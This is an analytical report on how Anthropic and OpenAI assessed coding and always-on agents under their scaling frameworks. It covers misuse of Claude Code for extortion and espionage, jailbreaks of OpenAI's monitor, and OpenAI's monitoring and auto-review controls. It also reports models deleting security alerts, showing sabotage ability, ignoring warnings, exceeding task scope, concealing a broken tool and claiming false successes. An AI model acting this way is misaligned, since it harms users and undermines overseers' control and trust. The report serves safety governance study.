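Anthropic placed Opus 4 at the higher safety level because it could not show that the model was safely below its CBRN threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot make a convincing case that the model has not. Anthropic therefore applies the higher level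 when in doubt, without the special precautionary label that OpenAI needed for ChatGPT agent.

The table shows the main results behind the decision, along with one coding test from the autonomy assessment.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people without Claude | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; serious from 5 times |
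| First long virology task | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3; above 0.8 indicates it |
| Second long virology task | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same |
| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Hard software engineering tasks solved | 15.4 of 42 | 16.6 of 42 | More than half |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. On average, people without Claude scored 25% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

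Anthropic concluded that the ratio of 2.53, although within its acceptable range, was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. The groups were too small to safely treat the result as a pass. The people without Claude averaged 25%, with a margin of error of 13 points, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the ratio to 2.8.

The results also show that Opus 4's ability to use tools and work as an agent affected its level, through tests of the model done before any question of a product arose. On written questions about weapons, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than earlier Claude models. It pulled ahead on the long virology tasks, which it worked through as an agent, and in the planning trial, where participants could use the Research feature of the regular Claude website. Anthropic cited better tool use among its reasons for concern.

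Timing influenced Anthropic's decision to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, as it did with ChatGPT agent two months later. In February, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that Anthropic started work on the safeguards although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require them. Anthropic later explained that launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 let it refine the protections before it needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

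The new safeguards had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic ran classifiers that monitor users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous CBRN content. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Neither part limits what Claude Code can do on a customer's computer.

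### Where the reasoning is exposed

Anthropic's method depends on its test scaffolds being at least as good as any a customer might use, and its own results give reasons to doubt that they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four of Anthropic's ordinary challenges involving several connected machines, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic then tried the model with a specialised scaffold, developed with outside collaborators, that handled the low-level steps of an attack. In two of three simulated networks, the model achieved every objective at least once in five attempts. The comparison is rough because the challenges were different, but it suggests that a better scaffold could let the model succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail.

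Anthropic gave this result little weight in the rating because the harness did not work outside those scenarios. That was reasonable in February 2025, when building a more general harness would have taken considerable skill. But this reason is less lasting than a low score would have been, because someone could improve the harness without changing the model.

The opposite problem, a scaffold that suits an old model better than a new one, affected one of the AI research tests. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. All three scores were far below the limit of 0.6, so the fault probably did not change the decision, but it could have if the scores had been close to the limit.

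A second problem is that a capability test measures what a model can do on one task, but an agent product also determines how easily someone can repeat that task against many targets. Better scaffolds in the tests would not solve this. Anthropic recognised the problem in its threat models for the Claude 4 card, which described a large increase in small, unsophisticated cyberattacks. It estimated that such an attack on a large company typically costs from a few million to tens of millions of dollars. The total damage could be very large even though no single attack would be a catastrophe.

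Under Anthropic's policy, that concern could not lead to a higher level. From October 2024 to the end of version 2.2, the policy put cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" and set no threshold for them. The company tested every major model for hacking ability, and in May 2025 it judged that the Claude 4 models did not have catastrophic cyber abilities, although one of them had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. Even a much worse result would not have triggered a required set of safeguards, and the policy left any response to the company's discretion.

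Anthropic left out a threshold for cybersecurity because the same skills help defenders, who also need to find flaws in software, and because it was unsure whether the harm from hacking would be catastrophic. But the omission weakened the argument for giving Claude Code its model's level, since the level didn't cover cybersecurity, the area in which a coding agent is most obviously useful to a criminal.

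### Criminals and spies in Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code did much of the technical work and helped with decisions such as how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

In November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The agent also made mistakes and sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the operators had to check its results.

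During this period, Claude Code ran mainly on Sonnet 4, at ASL-2, and on Opus 4 and its update Opus 4.1, at ASL-3. Moving Sonnet 4 up to ASL-3 would have added no defence designed to stop either campaign, because the ASL-3 measures against misuse covered only CBRN weapons and the security measures protected the model weights from theft.

These cases do not prove that Anthropic had rated its models wrongly. The spies succeeded against only a few of their targets, and the extortion campaign required no abilities beyond those of a competent human team, though it needed fewer people. The first case fits the threat model Anthropic published in May, in which attackers with modest resources multiply their output. It also weakens the company's October 2024 argument that people who depend on automation lack the knowledge to do great harm, though that argument concerned a screen-based skill and a weaker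 model.

Both campaigns also got past safeguards that had done well in testing. For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gave its models 150 clearly prohibited coding requests and 100 borderline or harmless ones, with the same coding tools the models had in its capability tests. Without extra safeguards, Opus 4 responded appropriately 88% of the time and Sonnet 4 90%. With them, both came close to 100%. A fixed set of requests cannot show how the models will respond to a determined attacker who keeps adjusting the approach.

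Anthropic responded by changing its monitoring and left its ratings as they were. After the extortion case it banned the accounts, built a classifier for such activity, added a new detection method and shared technical details with the authorities. After the espionage case it banned more accounts, notified the affected organisations and expanded its detection of cyberattacks. Relying on monitoring was sensible for problems that only appear in use, since Anthropic can update a classifier within days and cannot observe a campaign against 17 organisations in a test before release. As a result, though, customers and regulators could learn little from the public level about the most serious misuse of Claude Code then known.

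The system cards also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, has a section on malicious use of Claude Code. That section appears under agentic safety, separate from the assessment that determined the model's level.

### Claude for Chrome and Cowork

Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next agent products. In August 2025 it gave 1,000 subscribers Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic limited the first release mainly because of prompt injection. It also blocked Claude from some kinds of websites, such as financial services, and had it ask before risky actions like purchases. By December all paying subscribers could use the extension.

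Cowork followed in January 2026. It lets people who do not program give Claude the kind of work that Claude Code does. The user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude can sort the files in it, write documents or build a spreadsheet. Anthropic warned users about prompt injection and about unclear instructions that might lead Claude to delete files. As with the browser extension, Anthropic addressed these risks through permissions and advice, and did not issue a safety level for the product.

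This was consistent with the logic of Anthropic's policy. Both products ran on Claude models that had undergone threshold tests with terminals, search and other tools, and neither product gave a weapons-maker obvious help that those tests had left out. The weak point is again what the products connect to, because a browser in which the user has already logged in gives an agent access to accounts, payment details and private messages that no test environment contains. That access matters most for fraud and theft, which the policy's thresholds don't cover.

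### Risk reports and the 2026 system cards

The Risk Reports under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy can cover agent products by covering the models they are built on. Version 3 also moved the policy's threshold for AI research closer to measuring use at scale. Anthropic clarified in April that AI reaches the threshold when it doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and that making individual researchers twice as productive is not enough.

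A test of one model on one task cannot show whether that has happened, because the answer depends on how many agents a company runs, how well their software coordinates them and how much work people hand over to them. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, that use counts too. For this one risk, the policy now considers these factors, which the earlier levels left out. A comparable measure for cybersecurity would count attacks and victims rather than solved challenges.

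Anthropic still makes its risk determinations about models. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities", a category for chemical and biological risk, and deployed it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. According to the company's summary, one of its threat models for autonomy also applies to Sonnet 5.5. These decisions affect people who use the model through Claude Code, just as the decisions about Opus 4 affected customers in 2025.

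Tests of agents have meanwhile become more specific. In one system card that still used the ASL scale, Anthropic tested safeguards against malicious use separately for coding agents in general, Claude Code and computer use, and tested resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browsing. It put the tests for the safety level in their own chapter, and did not distinguish between its products when it decided how dangerous the underlying model was.

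The card for Claude Sonnet 5 added tests of whether an agent would run an influence operation on its own. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. This is a drawback for a coding agent because security engineers send many of the same requests as attackers.

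## When OpenAI's coding agent was rated above its general model

Anthropic runs Claude Code on its general models, but OpenAI trained separate models for its coding agent, Codex, and rated them individually. In February 2026, it treated one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, a label it had not yet given to any general model. Critics accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for models with that label. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that can also work on their own for long periods.

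### From codex-1 to GPT-5.2-Codex

Codex began in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for software engineering. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in every category, so codex-1, like o3 Operator a week later, could fall under the framework's exception for fine-tuned models. The exception matters more for codex-1 because programming is much closer to hacking than Operator's form-filling is.

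GPT-5-Codex, built on GPT-5, followed in September. Like GPT-5, it was rated High in biology, but it remained below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI still introduced cybersecurity safeguards with it, including safety training and monitoring for abuse, and kept building on them for later Codex models, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained for compaction. Compaction lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI wrote that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens on one task. It called the model "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High.

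OpenAI said the same of GPT-5.2-Codex in December, and expected its models to cross the threshold soon. By then it had examined past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, and found that each had required three skills. It used a different test for each:

- **Finding advanced flaws.** In professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model had 12 attempts to break into a system or crack a program.
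- **Working consistently.** In CVE-Bench, the model attacked web applications with real flaws, without seeing their source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each and counted every failure.
- **Carrying out a whole attack.** In the Cyber Range, the model had to work its way through a simulated network. It passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

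OpenAI would consider a model High only if it did very well on all three tests. Even that would not prove the model was High, because the challenges had no active defenders and the simulated networks were tidier than real ones. GPT-5.2-Codex got the highest score of any OpenAI model so far on the capture-the-flag challenges, partly because of compaction. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership still placed it below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, rule out large-scale attacks.

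### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes a model that combines GPT-5.2-Codex's programming with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but it could not rule out a High rating because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three tests.

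The clearest improvement was in the Cyber Range, which OpenAI had just expanded from 11 scenarios to 15. The table includes GPT-5.4 Thinking, the general model that followed in March.

| Model | Type | Solved, original 11 | Solved, all 15 | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Coding | 9 | 9 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | General | 7 | At least 7 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 8 | 8 | Below High |
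| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 10 | 12 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | General | 10 | 11 | Treated as High |

The figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking is a minimum because OpenAI had not fully tested it on the new scenarios and counted them as failures.

In one of the new scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. OpenAI built another scenario around a software flaw from 2025 and originally planned to run it with browsing on. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw with browsing off, by probing the service directly.

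The model also found routes OpenAI had not planned. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off too many alarms to finish the task, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI closed that route, and the model failed the scenario.

The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more consistent is much weaker. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. That is a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. The Cyber Range results show greater ability, but they are weak evidence of consistency because a model can pass that test with one success in 16. Insufficient consistency had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

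Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured GPT-5.3-Codex's success rates at 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws and 53% on evading detection. The older general model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line version of Codex, where it often asked for hints or gave up and had to be restarted, but ran the older models in its own harness. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which test planning and recovery from errors. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture", which fits OpenAI's own description of the rating as precautionary.

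### Safeguards for a hacking tool that defenders also need

To detect misuse, OpenAI adapted the two-stage monitor it had built for ChatGPT agent's biological risks. Security engineers need many of the same techniques as criminals, so OpenAI could not block all cybersecurity requests. It trained the model to help with ordinary security work and to refuse harmful actions such as stealing passwords. It also sent some suspicious traffic to a less capable model and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity.

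The monitor's second stage missed about 22% of dangerous prompts and 11% of dangerous answers in a deliberately hard test. Only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Testers who attacked this stage for 1,375 hours found six universal jailbreaks, and AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that jailbreaks took effort to find and that account monitoring would still catch people who used them.

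### GPT-5.4 Thinking, a month later

On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model it released with the safeguards for High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the same reason as for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is that the model passed every threshold, so the company could not rule out that it was High. OpenAI ran the tests again instead of carrying the rating over, and found the general model slightly weaker than the coding model on CVE-Bench and in the Cyber Range.

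GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 86.27% on CVE-Bench, succeeding in 88 of 102 attempts. That is about one attempt fewer than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to be rated High. OpenAI does not state the cutoff, and the 87% it reported for GPT-5.2-Codex in February may come from a later run than the one it used in December. Still, such a small difference cannot explain why OpenAI rated only GPT-5.4 Thinking High. The Cyber Range results, or the advisory group's judgment of the evidence as a whole, must have counted for more.

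OpenAI reused its analysis of likely attackers and its categories of dangerous content from GPT-5.3-Codex, but changed how it responded to suspicious use. It stopped switching users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages for some customers, mainly unvetted ones whose data it does not retain. This was the second time OpenAI had carried safeguards over from an agent to a general model, after doing so from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.

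A smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, came out on 17 March with ratings below High in all three categories. It scored 83.33% on CVE-Bench and 81.32% on the capture-the-flag challenges, where the full model scored 88.23%. Its biology rating depended on a comparison with GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated High as a precaution but had by then reconsidered. In a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, 5.2% of novices with AI help completed a key series of virology tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology after all, and that GPT-5.4 mini, with similar scores, had not either.

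By July, a model's small size no longer meant a lower cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

### Tools, specialised training or a newer model

Codex's tools do not explain why a coding agent reached High before a general model. In the capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI gave its general and coding models the same Linux machine, attack software and harness, and GPT-5.2 Thinking still remained below High. Codex also gives the model less freedom than the tests did, since by default it blocks network access and limits file changes to the user's current project.

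Specialised training probably helped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved more of the original network scenarios than the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking, and compaction contributed to GPT-5.2-Codex's record on the capture-the-flag challenges. But GPT-5.2-Codex solved only one more Cyber Range scenario than GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it solved that one by a route OpenAI had not intended. Even with specialised training, neither coding model reached High.

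The remaining explanation is a better underlying model, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the coding training using OpenAI's tests. The best comparison would be between GPT-5.3-Codex and a general GPT-5.3 Thinking, but OpenAI never released a model by that name. GPT-5.4 Thinking is a poor substitute because it was newer and incorporated much of the coding work. The Decoder described it as combining coding, reasoning and computer use in one model. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of Irregular's 11 long scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved none, so specialising in code was evidently not necessary for the kind of planning they required.

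The coding agent may have been rated High first largely because of OpenAI's release schedule. A general model of the same generation might well have received the same rating if OpenAI had released one in February. Rating the new weights separately was still worthwhile, because if OpenAI had carried GPT-5.2 Thinking's rating over to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have released the model with a rating below High and without most of these safeguards.

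### The disputed clause

A High rating in cybersecurity also triggers a requirement to guard against the model itself, rather than against criminals. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". This clause covers use inside OpenAI, where staff run Codex on the company's own systems, and not the public release.

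The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a note in the system card, where it explained that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It believed the model lacked that autonomy.

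The quoted words appear in the same row of the framework's table, but in a different column, which describes the risk. A model that combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, weakening the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI reads this description as a limit on the safeguards listed beside it. That reading makes sense as policy, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage.

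It is less convincing as a reading of the text, because the requirement contains no condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should support that claim with evidence in a Safeguards Report, not use it as a reason to skip the report. AI Lab Watch had noted in 2025, well before the dispute, that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

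Whether OpenAI had kept its commitment depended on which reading applied. The company had monitored internal use of its models for five months, and by February its system covered all internal use of Codex with standard scaffolds. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

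### An ability that OpenAI could not measure

Version 2 of the framework stopped rating autonomy as a category. Under OpenAI's reading, however, a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Previously, the High rating alone had been enough to require them. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on its experts' opinion and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

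OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two judgments. It labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but it decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy as well, it would have needed to rule out long-range autonomy, which is hard to do without a good test, before leaving out the safeguards.

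The evidence on autonomy was mixed. To meet the framework's demanding definition, a model's unsupervised actions must be enough for a severe attack and include deceiving people where necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, which supports OpenAI's view that it fell short. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project also said that a previous, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work.

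Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had low rates of covert behaviour but was much more able to sabotage AI research than GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, counting the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.66 for the earlier model. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage and used short tasks, so the tests measured its skill but not whether it would attempt sabotage unprompted or could sustain it over longer tasks. Apollo still warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied mainly on such an inability.

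OpenAI was therefore probably right that GPT-5.3-Codex could not run a long attack by itself, but the framework may still have required the safeguards. The company could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release, as the Midas Project said it should have. OpenAI treats loss of control as a risk in its own right in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under the Californian law. It grades that risk in three tiers according to a model's autonomy and ability to deceive, though it calls most of this scheme exploratory.

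### What followed

In March, OpenAI repeated its interpretation for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added one new piece of evidence. While monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex and similar models, it had seen only a limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal. This evidence was more informative than a score on command-line tasks, but OpenAI published no figures.

The factual basis for the exemption weakened over the summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described an internal model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests missed, and it paused access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards.

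The breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed that same month, reopened the argument. The models involved reportedly operated independently for days. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said that a model which could do this "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. His point applies to the later models and does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the risk threshold, but said it would publish a technical report after a review. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

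California's Attorney General declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. OpenAI had promised to state the autonomy condition more explicitly in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, but the disputed clause appears unchanged.

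## Browsers and always-on agents on models already rated High or Critical

A developer building an agent on a model below every threshold has to check whether the tools could push the model over one. If the model is already rated High or Critical, a browser or a longer running time can hardly raise the rating, so the developer mainly has to check whether the model's safeguards still work in the new product. A monitor designed for short coding sessions might perform differently on tasks that run for several days. A rule that the agent must ask permission also works differently when the user is asleep and can't respond.

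Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a product built on a High model needs new work if it creates risks that the existing Safeguards Report does not address. ChatGPT Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, is an example. OpenAI was already treating both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High in biology, and ChatGPT agent already had a browser, so another biology rating would have added little to an assessment of Atlas's agent mode. It was more useful to examine what an agent might do in a browser where the user is already logged in to other accounts, which the biology monitors were not designed to assess. Atlas's agent also ran for only a short time, which limited how much it could do before someone checked on it, but Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, can keep working while the user is away.

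### Why GPT-6 Astra was Critical

Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it believed that Astra met the threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

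The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

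Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had memorized some of the older flaws, so it built a second test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successes against two. The rating therefore involved some judgment, though it was firmer than the precautionary High labels OpenAI had given earlier models. Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary.

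OpenAI ran the browser and operating system tests in the ordinary Codex harness, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. This strengthens its argument for applying the rating to dots, because the evidence already included long, unsupervised work by groups of agents.

### The safeguards on Astra's tool use

OpenAI wrote that Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously meant the framework required safeguards even for use by OpenAI's own staff. It did not repeat the argument about long-range autonomy it had made for GPT-5.3-Codex.

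Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, tested its alignment before staff could use it and monitored all its tool use. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the monitoring added roughly 20% to computing costs and was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The article also said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

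For customers, OpenAI added a similar monitor to Astra's tool use in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, an interface for outside programmers. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or deleting something without permission. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then review what happened and let the agent continue. The agent does not wait for these checks, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

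Separate safeguards guard against malicious users. Astra refuses many cyber requests, and other monitors block dangerous biological and cyber content that it does not refuse. OpenAI relaxes some of these limits for verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real by using it, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

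The gap between those two figures is why a new product matters even when the model's rating cannot go any higher. If an agent's software weakened the standard safeguards, Astra would still be rated Critical, but ordinary customers could use much more of the capability that led to that rating.

### A borrowed rating and a new decision on safeguards

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that OpenAI's dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that users can give them access to a laptop. In one of the company's examples, a dot detected that a user had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved. Dots can start background research without being asked, but only with tools that read information. During that research they cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Further actions go through separate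 checks, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change their own passwords.

*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these protections for customers, but OpenAI made its framework decision in an appendix added to Astra's system card the same day. The original card, from 3 September, already covered long-running work with tools and subordinate agents. In the appendix, OpenAI wrote that such setups were "not new", but that it needed to test how open-ended work and a time budget affected the model's behaviour.

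The appendix carries over Astra's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, refers readers to Astra's tests, and reports no new capability tests for either category. However, OpenAI made a separate decision on safeguards. It prepared a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient for dots to launch. OpenAI assessed dots for weaknesses in its safeguards, rather than for new abilities in the product as it had with Operator in January 2025.

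The product could safely inherit the model's cybersecurity rating, since the framework has no level above Critical. In the other categories, the product could have warranted a higher rating than the model. In biology, a model can reach Critical by completing the whole production of a threat without human intervention, and an always-on agent with outside tools is closer to that description than a chatbot is. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. It came closest on a test of viral vector design, scoring 0.528 with Python and web search against a threshold of 0.600.

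OpenAI's appendix has no entry for AI self-improvement, the only category in which Astra was rated below High. One of the tests used for that rating gave the model five hours and a single graphics processor to improve a small AI model. A dot can work for longer, so the test results do not fully cover it. The gap is probably minor, because an agent with one cloud computer has little of the computing power needed for frontier AI research, but a sentence explaining the omission would have helped.

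### Whether the safeguards held

OpenAI tested the protections against misuse by running the same model in the dots and Codex harnesses and comparing how often the system blocked cyber requests. It tested the effect of longer work mostly by giving Astra a simulated time budget of four minutes to a year, with a clock and the ability to wait. The table also includes two tests in the dots harness itself.

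| Test | Dots or simulated time budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for exploits and simulated attacks: blocked | 92% | 92% in Codex |
| High-risk cyber activity: blocked | 87.5% | 85% in Codex |
| Continued after a warning forbade the action | 15.0–17.2% | 17.4% at maximum reasoning, no time budget |
| Failed to admit that the search tool was broken | 2.5–3.3% | 1.6% at maximum reasoning, no time budget |
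| Seriously misaligned action in simulated office work | 0.84% | Slightly higher in Codex |
| Exceeded the scope of a task, after ten other tasks | 19.7% | 8.6% after five other tasks |

The first two rows are the most relevant to the Critical rating, and they suggest that the new harness did not weaken the cyber safeguards. OpenAI did not give the number of requests, so the results don't establish an improvement. If the high-risk set had 40 requests, for instance, the difference between 85% and 87.5% would be a single request.

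A comparison with Codex can show that dots are no worse than an existing product, but not that the existing product is safe enough. In the warning test, for example, Astra ignored the warning in roughly one run in six, regardless of its time budget. No test actually ran for a year, and OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was far from anything in the model's training and that the model may have engaged less with the task.

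In the test with a chain of tasks, the agent broke its limits more often in longer runs, which a shorter assessment would have missed. Each run had a first task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one. What the agent was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so, and the agent had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The share of runs with a violation was roughly twice as high with ten middle tasks as with five. None of the violations was severe. Typical ones were carrying information between unrelated tasks or making an unrequested edit to a shared document.

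A constant 2% chance of a violation for each middle task would produce rates of about 10% and 18%, close to what OpenAI found. At the same rate, about 64% of runs with 50 middle tasks would contain a violation, though this extrapolates from only two points. OpenAI says that the same problems can arise in long Codex sessions, and it found that setting an explicit reasoning budget improved results in the longer version of the test. Still, people will give an always-on agent far more than a dozen tasks, so the test probably understates how often these small violations will occur while a dot is in use.

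Dots did better when a change was explicit. In another test, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the scope of its work partway through a task, and Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed.

### A second model checks the action

OpenAI adapted auto-review from Codex so that a separate model examines certain actions before a dot takes them. If the model classifies an action as unsafe, it blocks the action and sends the agent an instruction not to try anything similar. Unlike the misalignment monitor, which runs while the agent works, this check can prevent the first harmful step.

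OpenAI tested auto-review on 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, including disclosing private data, deleting files and spending money. It made the examples by editing records of its own employees' dots, such as by removing the part of a message that had authorised the action. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often the reviewer interfered with ordinary work.

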